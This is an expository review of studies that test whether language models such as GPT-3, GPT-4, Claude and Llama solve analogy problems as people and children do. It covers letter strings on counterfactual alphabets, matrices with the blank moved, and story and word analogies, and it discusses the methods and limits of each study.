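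The design also controls for the wording of the prompt. The prompts for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all included the line "Use this fictional alphabet", followed by the alphabet, even when it was in its ordinary order. That instruction therefore can't explain a lower score on the permuted alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell tried three prompts and used Hodel and West's, which worked best for all three models.

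The first version of the study, with 136 participants, covered only problems without added generalizations. For the extended version, Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people online and paid each of them $7 to solve 14 problems. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across alphabets. The models' accuracy fell when the letters were reordered and fell sharply again when symbols replaced letters. The table gives the percentage of preferred answers, averaged over all alphabets, including the ordinary one.

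| | No added generalization | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

GPT-4 was the newest of the three models but did no better than GPT-3 on the simplest problems. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to chat may have weakened their ability to complete patterns.

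The models also did better on some transformations than on others. They were about as good as people at extending a sequence, and GPT-3 was also about as good at removing a redundant letter. In Hodel and West's experiment, however, GPT-3 almost always failed to extend a sequence when the alphabet was new and the interval was 2. The alphabets also differed, but the comparison suggests that the wider interval caused much of the drop in performance. Extending a string by one letter also resembles predicting what comes next, which is what language models are trained to do.

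### Why the contrast with people shrinks on hard problems

GPT-4 trailed people by 30 points on the simplest problems but by only 6.5 points on those with three added generalizations. The gap narrowed because people's scores fell much further than GPT-4's. On the hardest problems, both people and models had similarly low scores across all the alphabets.

GPT-4's score on the hardest problems holds steady across alphabets, which by the critics' own prediction is a sign of abstraction. But the score is already near the bottom and has little room to fall, so its steadiness is weak evidence either way. The counterfactual method works only where the solver does well on the ordinary version, which here is mostly the simplest problems.

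Agreement among people justifies the answer key, but on the hardest problems people gave the designers' answer only about a quarter of the time. Some surely made mistakes, but others may have preferred a different answer, so the key is a poor standard for judging either people or models on these problems.

People's accuracy also dropped substantially on symbol alphabets once a problem had one added generalization. This distorts the near-tie in the table between people (35.8%) and GPT-3 (33.3%), because the human average includes those symbol problems, which made up more than a quarter of the human answers. GPT-3's average leaves them out because OpenAI had withdrawn the model by then. People were therefore much steadier than the models on simple problems, but the difference shrank as problems required more generalizations.

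### Could the models read the new alphabets?

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks, which asked for the letter before or after a given one. For the permuted alphabets, it covers only questions in which at least one of the two letters was out of its usual place.

| | Next letter | Previous letter | Next symbol | Previous symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
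| GPT-3 | 82 | not tested | 100 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 75 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The symbol results are the critics' best evidence. GPT-3 and GPT-4 named the next symbol correctly every time, yet all three models did worst on analogies in symbols, so failure to find a neighbour in the list cannot explain the poor results. However, the comparison is based on few problems, since there were only 40 of the simplest symbol analogies and they covered only successors and predecessors.

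The check is less conclusive for GPT-3 on permuted alphabets. A successor problem takes at least two lookups, one to recognize the relation in the source and one to apply it to the target. If each succeeded 82% of the time, independently of the other, both would succeed only 67% of the time. Part of GPT-3's drop could come from misreading the list. GPT-4 almost never misread it, so its drop needs another explanation.

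On "previous letter" questions that involved a moved letter, GPT-3.5 scored 49% when two letters of the alphabet had moved, 72% when five had, 92% when 10 had, and 87% when 20 had. It did worst on the least scrambled alphabet, although one would expect more scrambling to make the task harder. An alphabet with only two letters out of place looks almost ordinary, so GPT-3.5 may have kept using the usual order despite being given the new one. The 49% comes from only 28 questions, but the pattern fits reliance on a familiar sequence.

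### What the wrong answers looked like

Lewis and Mitchell also sorted samples of wrong answers by hand, about 160 from each of two models and 184 from people. The examples in the table are answers to a b c d → a b c e with the target i j k l, where the preferred answer is i j k m.

| Kind of wrong answer | Example | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits another rule, such as "replace the last letter with e" | i j k e | 39% | 6% | 22% |
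| Applies a rule that the source does not support | i j k l m | 15% | 31% | 33% |
| Resembles the target but follows no clear rule | i j k q | 34% | 55% | 43% |
| Has no clear connection with the target | z y x b | 13% | 8% | 3% |

When people's answers differed from the answer key, they were much more likely than the models' to follow another rule that fit the problem. Some of these rules were inventive. In problems about fixing a sequence, for instance, people counted how many places the wrong letter had moved and moved the corresponding letter in the target by the same amount. GPT-4's alternative rules were all literal, such as "replace the last letter with e".

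Both models sometimes answered from the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which very few people did. They also repeated or reversed the target, or added two letters instead of one. The critics' account most directly predicts the use of the ordinary alphabet, but any solver that loses track of a multi-step task could make the other mistakes. The model samples contain five errors from each kind of problem in each alphabet, so the percentages don't show how often each error occurred overall.

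### Answering without working

Lewis and Mitchell required the models to answer immediately, without asking for written reasoning. The prompt ended with an open bracket, and the researchers discarded any output after the closing bracket. They left reasoning models, which are trained to write out long intermediate steps, for later work. They defend this approach by saying that Webb and colleagues had made their claim about simple zero-shot prompts and had called this the case of particular interest.

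That makes it a fair test of the original claim, but a less even comparison with people. Participants had about two minutes per problem, based on the 20 to 30 minutes the researchers expected the session to take. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that people overcome the tendency to fall back on familiar material by deliberately monitoring and correcting their own thinking. If so, part of the human advantage may come from having time to deliberate. The experiment cannot show how much of the gap would remain if the models could work through a problem before answering.

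The conclusion also became narrower in the final version. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the extended study in February 2025 under the new title *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*. The conclusion in its abstract is about GPT models, while the preprint's was about large language models in general.

### Children, adults and four models

A third study tested models from more companies and added children. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) compared 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults, and four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemma 2 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Mitchell also co-wrote this study, so it is not wholly independent of the previous one.

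Each person solved five problems in the Latin alphabet, then matching problems in the Greek alphabet and in a list of twelve keyboard symbols that begins `* @ % ! ^ #`. The first problem, `a b` → `a c`, becomes `* @` → `* %` in symbols. The researchers intended Greek to be a small change from the familiar alphabet and the symbols to be a large one. They described both to the children as "secret code" letters. The table shows the Latin problems and the percentage of preferred answers to each, averaged over the three alphabets.

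| Source | Target | Preferred answer | Adults | Children | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b → a c | g h | g i | 97 | 85 | 92 |
| c d → c c e e | m n | m m o o | 94 | 75 | 73 |
| e f → e h | k l | k n | 82 | 52 | 45 |
| d e → d f f | g h | g i i | 94 | 76 | 78 |
| c d → b d | m m n n | l l n n | 81 | 38 | 39 |

GPT-4o and the children were strikingly similar in which problems were hard for them. Both had the most trouble with moving back one place and moving forward two. Webb and colleagues would probably see this as another human-like pattern of difficulty. Their results look less alike when the scores are divided by alphabet instead of by problem.

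| | Latin | Greek | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |

In the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o did about as well as the adults and beat the children by 23 points, but on signs it scored 19 points below the children. All four models showed statistically significant declines with each change of alphabet, while neither group of people fell below its Latin score on either of the other alphabets. Including children makes this result stronger than a comparison with adults alone. Three of the four models beat the children on the Latin version, so greater skill at the puzzles can't explain the children's steady scores.

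Still, GPT-4o gave the preferred answer to almost half of the problems written in symbols. A guess would almost never be right, because the solver has to produce the whole string, so a good deal of the ability carried over. The results suggest that the model has learned the relation but applies it less reliably outside familiar sequences, which explains them better than recitation alone.

### How far the testing conditions contributed

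People and models took slightly different tests. Only the models received the worked example "if a changes to b, then j changes to k", though the adults had a different example with feedback. People saw Greek letters, but the models saw the letters' names, such as "alpha" and "beta", because the researchers had found that the models could list the alphabet in that form. The drop on Greek therefore can't come from not knowing the alphabet's order. But replies could be no longer than ten tokens, and an answer such as "lambda lambda nu nu" takes up much of that. A model that began with a few words of explanation could run out of room, and none of the models could work through the problem in writing.

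The prompt format had a large effect on scores. In a small trial of five formats, Claude 3.5 scored from 53% to 88%, a larger difference than the drop in its score when Latin letters were replaced with signs. Stevenson and colleagues used the format that worked best across the four models. A format that Webb and colleagues had favoured did badly on signs, probably because it put the strings in square brackets, which are themselves signs.

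They also kept each model's earlier problems and answers in the prompt, so that it could learn during the test as people can. This history usually helped. But on signs, Llama scored 20% with it and 43% without it, and Gemma scored 4% with it and 20% without it, so the procedure partly explains their very low scores in the main results. Even without the history, both models did clearly better on Latin letters than on signs.

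The order of the signs also affected accuracy. Computers store each character as a number, and the original list did not follow numerical order. When the researchers rearranged the signs into that order, Claude's score rose from 40% to 72% and Gemma's from 4% to 36%. Llama improved only from 20% to 28%, and GPT-4o stayed at 60%. Average accuracy across the four models rose from 31% to 49%, compared with 74% in the Latin alphabet. Part of the original drop therefore depended on one arbitrary order. But critics can also cite this result, because lists of characters in numerical order are common in text about computing, and a solver that relied only on the list in the prompt would not do better with a familiar one.

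### Finding a neighbour and applying a rule

Stevenson and colleagues used two simpler tasks to look for the source of the failures. In the first, the model saw one of the three lists and had to name the item one or two places before or after a given item. All the models did better with one place than with two, which could explain their trouble with e f → e h. Llama did well on both alphabets but not on signs, much as it had on the analogies.

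Claude's results don't fit that explanation. It found neighbours about equally well in all three lists, but its analogy accuracy fell from 68% in Latin to 46% on signs. GPT-4o also found neighbours well in both Latin and Greek, but its analogy score dropped by 22 points from Latin to Greek. Like GPT-4 in Lewis and Mitchell's checks, both models had the information they needed but often failed to use it in the analogy.

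The second task reduced each analogy to a single rule. For "previous letter", the model saw d change to c and had to say what h changes to. All four models could apply every rule in the Latin alphabet. They could also apply repetition, such as c d → c d d, to Greek letters and signs without difficulty. But with signs, they all had trouble moving back or moving forward two places, though they could sometimes move forward one.

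Unlike repeating an item, moving along the list requires knowledge of its order. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models fail to carry over the idea of an alphabet as an ordered sequence, even when given the list. The contrast with repetition supports this, because the models could copy an abstract pattern into unfamiliar signs when it did not depend on order. However, each task had only five trials per rule, enough to reveal a complete failure but not to measure a moderate one.

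### Literal answers

In this study, the models sometimes copied the new letters literally, an error that neither the adults nor the children made. If a b changes to a c c, for example, the preferred answer for g h is g i i, but the literal answer is g c c. Literal answers made up 21% of all Gemma's responses, 13% of GPT-4o's, 8% of Llama's and 5% of Claude's. Claude more often applied half of the change, answering g h h (repetition without the successor) or g i (the successor without repetition), as children often do when a problem overloads them.

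Literal answers do fit the example, though. Over the three alphabets, GPT-4o gave the preferred answer 65% of the time, and either the preferred or a literal answer 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the children. Counted this way, GPT-4o found a workable rule more often than the children did, but not always the one that people find natural. The totals combine all three alphabets, so they don't show whether GPT-4o gave literal answers more often when the order was unfamiliar, which would explain part of its drop.

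Among the remaining wrong answers, the models' were usually near misses, such as l m m n for l l n n, while the children's were often much further off. Three children answered "m m" to that problem. A child who loses track of the problem may give up on the string, whereas a model tends to produce something of the right length and general appearance. Near misses suggest partial success, but one would also expect them from a system that has learned what answers to such puzzles look like.

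The study also included smaller and older models from the same four companies, and the larger ones generally did better, especially on signs. This trend gives some reason to doubt that the weakness is permanent. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) has since tested a wider range of models on a scrambled alphabet.

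## The case that the ability is brittle, from changed matrices and stories

Letter strings are only one kind of analogy problem, and language models may have particular trouble with lists of letters. Lewis and Mitchell also changed Webb and colleagues' digit matrices and stories. They made two variants of the matrices. One replaced the digits with symbols. The other put the blank cell in a random position instead of always at the bottom right. Here is one matrix in all three forms:

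| Original | Symbols | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 6 | @ % & | 2 5 6 |
| 5 6 2 | % & @ | ? 6 2 |
| 6 2 ? | & @ ? | 6 2 5 |
| Answer: 5 | Answer: % | Answer: 5 |

All three follow the distribution-of-three rule, so a solver who has found it only has to see which item is missing.

Lewis and Mitchell recruited 301 people online and gave each person ten matrices in one of three forms. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all three forms. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

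| | Digits | Symbols | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

GPT-4 scored almost ten points higher than people on the original matrices but 29 points lower when the blank was moved. People did slightly better with the moved blank, so moving it did not make the problems harder for them.

### Why moving the blank did more harm than removing the digits

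Replacing every digit with a symbol changes a matrix's appearance more than moving the blank, which leaves the digits as they were. Yet the symbols lowered the models' scores by about two points, compared with 33 for moving the blank. A model that relied on familiar number patterns should have shown the opposite result. The symbol matrices are therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had abstracted the rules those matrices use.

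That evidence doesn't cover every rule, however, because Lewis and Mitchell left out progression problems on the grounds that symbols have no natural order. The remaining rules depend on which items are the same and which are different. Stevenson and colleagues found that in letter-string problems, models could repeat an unfamiliar symbol but had trouble moving along an unfamiliar list. Both sets of results may therefore show that models apply rules about sameness to new symbols more easily than rules about order.

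The drop with the moved blank most likely occurs because language models produce text from beginning to end. When the blank comes last, a model can find the answer by treating the matrix as a sequence and continuing it. If the blank is in the middle, continuing the sequence no longer gives the answer, and the model has to go back and supply an earlier item, though it still has all the information it needs. Lewis and Mitchell did not test this explanation, but it fits their letter-string results, where the models came closest to people at extending a sequence.

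Moving the blank can also change the calculation. Suppose the first row of a logic problem is 1, then 3, then a blank, and the rule is that the third cell combines the other two, so the answer is 1 3. If the blank is in the first cell instead, the solver needs a set that gives 1 3 when combined with 3. Either 1 or 1 3 would work, and the solver has to use the column to choose between them. This can't fully explain the models' drop in accuracy, because their accuracy also fell substantially on the other types of problem.

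Trouble finding the blank was probably not the main reason the models failed, either. Lewis and Mitchell showed each model a simple matrix nine times, with the blank in a different cell each time, and asked where it was. GPT-4 was right all nine times and GPT-3.5 six times, yet the two models had almost the same accuracy on the moved-blank problems.

If a general ability for analogical reasoning should work wherever the blank is, the drop shows that GPT-4 lacked part of that ability. But a model that had found the rule and could only apply it at the end of a sequence would show the same drop. Letting the model rearrange the matrix first could help distinguish these explanations. In the example above, moving the second row to the bottom and the first column to the far right puts the blank back in its usual corner without breaking the rule. Lewis and Mitchell told the models to give only the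 answer, so the models could not write out this step first. Reasoning models can work through such steps before answering, and *I-RAVEN-X*, by Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, tests them on harder matrices.

### Answer order and paraphrase

To test story analogies, Lewis and Mitchell reused Webb and colleagues' 18 far analogies. The order of the two candidate stories should not affect the answer, but in Webb and colleagues' data, GPT-4 solved 16 of the 18 problems when the correct story came first and 11 when it came second. When Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test, GPT-4 solved 18 and 13. Their roughly 240 human participants scored 78% in both orders.

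Lewis and Mitchell also suspected that the correct stories could be identified by their wording. In one story, Julius the mule thinks, "These pears seem to be rotten." In the matching correct story, Cindy thinks, "These records look really bad." The rest of the two stories is also parallel, sentence by sentence, while the incorrect story is not. Lewis and Mitchell rewrote each correct story to remove the parallels but keep the causal structure, which shortened Cindy's story from six sentences to three.

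| | Original stories | Correct story paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78% (564 of 720) | 70% (503 of 720) |
| GPT-4 | 86% (31 of 36) | 72% (26 of 36) |

GPT-4 lost more accuracy than people did in the paraphrase test, but it still scored slightly higher on both versions. The test is therefore evidence that the wording helped GPT-4, and evidently people too, but not that GPT-4 was worse than people at story analogies.

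Eighteen stories are too few to measure the effect of either answer order or paraphrasing. GPT-4 got five stories right in one order and wrong in the other. If order made no difference, all five would favour the same position about one time in 16. Webb and colleagues' data show a bias in the same direction, so the bias is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A score of 13 out of 18 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 49% to 88%. The evidence for a paraphrasing effect is weaker. GPT-4's score fell by about five percentage points more than people's did, a difference of two answers out of 36, and Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that they could not tell whether this was statistically significant.

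Running the same stories more often does not solve this problem. Inani and colleagues, whose newer models did about as well as people, ran each story 100 times with the order balanced, which removes the order bias from the average but adds no new stories. They also found a more basic weakness in the test, which is that a solver could apparently do well by choosing whichever candidate is more similar to the source overall. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, and then picked the candidate whose numbers were closer to the source's. This method chose the correct story 78% of the time, as often as Lewis and Mitchell's participants did, though the numbers may reflect some of a story's structure.

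The models improved when they first wrote themselves hints about the stories, with GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3.1 model each gaining about six points. In the example Inani and colleagues give, the hints compare the causes of events in each story and almost state the answer, so the gain probably comes from working through the problem before choosing.

### Stories that look alike and stories that work alike

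A better test would set surface similarity against shared structure. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) is such a test, with 1,096 problems based on short stories that people wrote to illustrate proverbs such as "no pain, no gain". Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. The correct story and the wrong one can each be near or far, depending on how closely they resemble the source story in features such as characters, actions and setting.

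In the hardest problems, the correct story is about a different subject from the source story, while the wrong one is about the same subject. In one problem, the source is about trouble at work. The wrong story is also about work but ends in the opposite way, and the correct story is about a break-up but follows the same course.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%. The last column comes from a program that picks the candidate with the more similar text.

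| Correct story | Wrong story | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | 98.6 | 94.0 | 88.1 | 84.3 |
| Near | Near | 97.2 | 92.5 | 81.3 | 71.5 |
| Far | Far | 96.8 | 57.1 | 50.4 | 12.6 |
| Far | Near | 91.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 1.0 |

GPT-4 scored 29% on the hardest problems, well below the score of around 50% expected from guessing. The other 71% of the time, it chose the story that looked like the source, although the prompt asked for the analogous one. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model of that period tended to match stories by surface resemblance rather than structure.

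Solved examples in the prompt helped only a little. They raised GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's scores by close to ten points on far analogies but lowered them on near ones, and GPT-4's scores changed little.

One reason for caution is that the human scores come from two research assistants who solved 120 of the problems. Another is that the text-similarity program scored 1% partly because Sourati and colleagues used the same program to choose far stories as unlike the source as possible. The results are also from 2023, as are those of Cheng, Qiu and colleagues in *StoryAnalogy*, a collection of 24,000 pairs of stories. On multiple-choice questions from that collection, ChatGPT scored about 30% and people over 85%.

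*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that both benchmarks are also unclear about what counts as an analogy. In the StoryAnalogy questions, the correct answer often copies the grammar of the source. For example, a judge making a sentence for a crime is matched with a doctor making a diagnosis of a disease. In ARN, two stories can illustrate the same proverb through opposite events. One analogous pair has a story about faithful children and a story about unfaithful ones. Lining up the events in order, as Gentner's theory suggests, would not reveal what these stories share. A low score on ARN may therefore reflect a failure to find the moral as well as a failure to map relations.

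### Giving the model abstractions to compare

If surface details mislead models on far analogies, removing those details should help. Khojasteh and colleagues tried this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model split the stories into events and gave each event an abstract label. In a story about an overworked man who gets a raise, "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload" and was assigned the role "struggle". A separate program then paired the events in the original story one to one with those in each candidate and chose the candidate with the best overall match.

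With Qwen's events, the program scored 24% on far analogies without labels and 47% with labels and roles. Llama's results improved by a similar amount. The abstractions removed most of the bias towards superficially similar stories, but 47% is still no better than guessing. On problems with a far correct story and a near wrong one, the best event labels reached only 41% or 42%. Qwen did score above 50% on all four kinds of ARN problem when it reduced each whole story to a single phrase, a method that suits ARN because the benchmark is built on proverbs.

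The models often gave events unhelpful labels. One model labelled "Lily told a joke" as "message speech", which is accurate but misses that Lily was using humour to get through a difficulty. Choosing a useful label requires knowing the event's role in the story. The instructions also mattered a great deal. Qwen scored 88% when it had to compare the messages of near stories, but 52% when it had to match their events. A model can evidently pick the right story without being able to match its parts when asked.

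### Looking for analogies that the model does not report

A model might also register an analogy internally and still give the wrong answer. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) used probes on StoryAnalogy questions, each with one analogous story and one that shared many nouns with the source. To rule out order effects, they counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the two stories in both orders.

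In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B, the probes distinguished analogous stories from merely similar ones with an average accuracy of 82.9%. Lee and colleagues also measured how many words in two stories were each other's closest match inside the model. The source matched the analogous story better when the model answered correctly, but in most layers it matched the misleading story better when the model answered wrongly. So the model seems to go wrong by lining up the wrong pair of stories, which is how such a mistake would arise under Gentner's theory. But the measurements don't show that the matching causes the answer, and the probes may have picked up the shared grammar that Khojasteh and colleagues noticed in these questions.

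In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared probes directly with models' answers. They used ARN stories and replaced the choice between two candidates with a ranking of many. Their main score runs from 0 to 1, reaching 1 when every analogous story ranks above all the others.

| | Analogous stories | Parallel phrases in sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.93 |
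| Same model, asked directly | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The paper's title fits only the results in the second column, on phrases with matching form in Augustine's Latin sermons. Even there, a program given only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The probe may therefore have relied on position, a cue that McGovern and colleagues removed from the prompts by shuffling the phrases. For stories, they found no sign of hidden knowledge. When prompted, Llama ranked an analogous story above an unrelated one only 49% of the time, and the probe did no better on the main score.

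GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ordered such pairs correctly 89% of the time, much more often than the small open models, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to newer systems. However, McGovern and colleagues mixed near and far stories in each ranking and did not report them separately, so their scores don't show how often the newer models still rank a story that looks like the source above one that shares its structure.

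## The case that models draw analogies, but not as people do

A model could match people's scores on analogy problems and still solve them by a different process. In that case, models could find abstract relations, as Webb and colleagues argue, and still fail where people do not, as their critics argue. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this middle position in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*.

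### Analogies between words and symbols

Musker and colleagues wanted problems that were unlikely to be in any training text and that drew on the meanings of words. Here is one:

| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| square | C C C |
| rectangle | c c c |
| circle | C C |
| oval | ? |

The intended answer is c c, because a rectangle is a stretched square, an oval is a stretched circle, and stretching the shape turns capitals into lowercase letters. The instructions called the symbols "drawings" and did not mention analogy. Each person answered four questions of the same type and saw the correct answer after each one. The models got the same help, because the earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt.

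Of the 194 participants, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, 132 took this first experiment. On the basic version, Pythia-12B, the weakest of the seven models, never gave the intended answer. Falcon-40B gave it about 10% of the time, GPT-3 50% and Claude 2 60%. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 405B did not differ significantly from the students, and Musker and colleagues describe them as matching human performance. That description is generous, because only 18 students took the basic version and each of the three models had estimated odds of giving the intended answer about half as high as the students'.

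### Changes that affected people and models differently

The clearest difference came from scrambling the rows, so that rectangle came first, then circle, then square. The problem contains the same information in any order, and the students did about as well as before. All three models did significantly worse than the students. Claude 3's odds of giving the intended answer were about a sixth of the students', and Llama's were about a tenth.

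An irrelevant extra row, such as "pillow" with the symbols A P, affected people and models about equally, lowering scores by about 25 percentage points for the students and for each of the three models.

Replacing all the words with unrelated ones lowered Claude 3's score by about 50 points from the basic version and GPT-4's by 40 to 60, compared with 15 for the students. With "banana, fireplace, bean, plug" on the left, a solver can ignore the words and continue the pattern in the symbols. Both models could continue that pattern, since they gave the intended answer 80% to 90% of the time when they saw only the symbols. Musker and colleagues infer that people notice when the words are useless and disregard them, while the models keep trying to use them. People have some of the same tendency. When only the last word was unrelated ("square, rectangle, circle, lime"), the students scored about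 50 points lower than with symbols alone.

The result for unrelated words is based on only 14 students, and the models' scores depended heavily on the prompt. Small changes in wording and layout moved GPT-4's score from about 20% to nearly 100% on the symbols-only version. The effect of row order is better supported, since it was tested with 17 students and all three models' scores dropped sharply.

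Another version tested whether solvers used the words at all. Solvers saw pants as H # H, glove as X # X, torso as V, foot as Z, head as M and shirt as V # V, and had to give the symbols for hat. The answer is M # M, because a hat goes on a head as a shirt goes on a torso. Someone using only the symbols would have about a one in four chance of picking the right string. The students and Claude 3 scored about 70%, but GPT-4 and Llama scored only about 35%. GPT-4 may therefore have solved many of the basic problems just by continuing the symbols, which is a reason not to assume that all models use the same process.

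In the second experiment, with 62 students, the symbols stood for features of the things named. In the example below, the kind of symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal, and the number of symbols shows how many legs it has.

| Animal | Symbols |
|---|---|
| horse | `* * * *` |
| ant | `! ! ! ! ! !` |
| chicken | `! !` |
| human | ? |

The answer is two asterisks. (The actual problem had four more animals.) The solver must pick out two features from everything they know about animals. Musker and colleagues argue that existing theories don't explain how people do this with ordinary concepts. Gentner's theory starts from relations that someone has already described, and Copycat works only with letters.

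Claude 3 did not differ significantly from the students on any of the four versions of this experiment. When the symbols encoded two categories, GPT-4 scored about 70%, compared with about 40% for the students, but it scored only 20% to 30% when the number of symbols mattered. Musker and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor counting rather than poor analogical reasoning.

They also sorted the wrong answers from the first experiment. The table shows the percentage of each solver's errors.

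| Kind of error | Students | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied a string from the problem | 19 | 24 | 4 |
| Right symbols in the wrong order | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong mixture of symbols from the problem | 56 | 50 | 28 |
| Other | 23 | 23 | 64 |

Claude 3's scores were closer to the students' than GPT-4's were, but GPT-4 made errors much more like theirs. This suggests that scores alone are a poor guide to whether a model works the way people do.

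Claude 3 performed much worse when asked to reason step by step. On one problem about shapes, it invented the rule that the first symbol is the first letter of the shape's name. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, solved that problem, but Musker and colleagues didn't test R1 on any others.

### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

A "how-possibly" explanation describes a process that could produce some behaviour, while a "how-actually" explanation identifies the process that does. An aeroplane, for example, shows one way something heavier than air can fly, but taking it apart would not explain how a bird flaps its wings.

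Musker and colleagues think that language models may show how human analogy could work (a "how-possibly" explanation) but are unlikely to show how it actually works (a "how-actually" explanation). Even a how-possibly explanation would matter to psychology, because if a general-purpose network can learn to solve these problems mostly by predicting text, theorists who believe that analogy requires special inborn machinery have more to prove. That would not show that children learn analogy in the same way, and the models need vastly more words than a child hears.

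Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, try to measure how closely a system's way of drawing analogies resembles people's. They list six mechanisms from psychological theories of analogy and metaphor, such as pairing each element with only one other, and give a system credit for each one it implements. Language models score 0.1 out of 1, while the Structure-Mapping Engine, a 1989 program that implements Gentner's theory, scores 0.6.

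The ranking is of limited use because the score measures agreement with a theory rather than with people. The program gets credit because its designers built that theory into it. Donvito and Lieto also give language models no credit for preferring connected systems of relations, although they call the evidence on that point unsettled.

### Association and arithmetic in word analogies

A solver might answer "legs" to "body is to feet as table is to what?" after working out that feet support a body as legs support a table. A solver could also give that answer by association, without reading the first pair, because "legs" is one of the first words that "table" brings to mind. Young children often answer this way. They may say "egg" when told that a horse belongs in a stable and asked where a chicken belongs.

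Arithmetic on word vectors is another possible route. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. For "A is to B as C is to D", the method predicts

D ≈ B − A + C

so that king − man + woman lands near queen. The difference B − A is meant to capture the relation. But if A and B have similar vectors, the difference is small and the result stays close to C. The method then amounts to finding a word similar to C, which is association again. In practice the nearest word is often one of the three in the question, and the expected answer comes first only because researchers exclude those three. The method also works better for some relations, such as capitals and countries, than for others, such as parts and wholes.

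Hiding the first pair of an analogy separates association from relation. A solver who sees only the third word, as in "table is to what?", has no relation to apply, so any success above chance must come from association or from the answer options. In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on eight models. Their problems came from a Dutch learning website where 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had solved 872 analogies. Each analogy had five answer options, all associated with the third word. The researchers removed 17 faulty problems and also tested 120 adults.

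The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last three columns, Johnson and colleagues removed every problem that the model had solved from the third word alone.

| | Full problem | Third word only | Full problem, remaining items | Age 7, same items | Age 12, same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 60 | 80 | 15 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 58 | 76 | 15 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 62 | 73 | 10 | 40 |
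| Aya | 67 | 49 | 54 | 21 | 49 |
| XLM-V | 59 | 28 | 51 | 24 | 55 |
| Command-R | 57 | 42 | 50 | 23 | 53 |
| RobBERT | 56 | 29 | 51 | 25 | 54 |
| GPT-3 | 55 | 31 | 47 | 24 | 52 |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models "rely heavily on association", and the second column shows that association would be enough to solve many of the problems. But adults who saw only the third word scored 57%, about the same as the best models, and few people would infer from this that adults ignore the first pair when they can see it.

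The third column is better evidence about what the models do with a full problem. On the remaining items, association had led the model to a wrong answer, so a model that always followed it would score close to zero, and one that guessed would score about 20%. Claude scored 80%, so it must have used the first pair. On the items it could solve by association, its score works out at about 90%. Association seems to help Claude, but it accounts for a fairly small part of its accuracy. The youngest children, the seven-year-olds, behaved much more like solvers who rely on association, scoring below chance on the items left over for the three best models.

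Like the children, most of the models did worse when the two pairs came from distant areas of meaning, and when a wrong option was more closely associated with the third word than the right one was. Claude was the exception, and neither factor significantly affected its performance. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) reports that distance also reduced accuracy in other models, which was 30% to 40% lower on problems like "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?" than on ones like "blindness is to sight as deafness is to what?"

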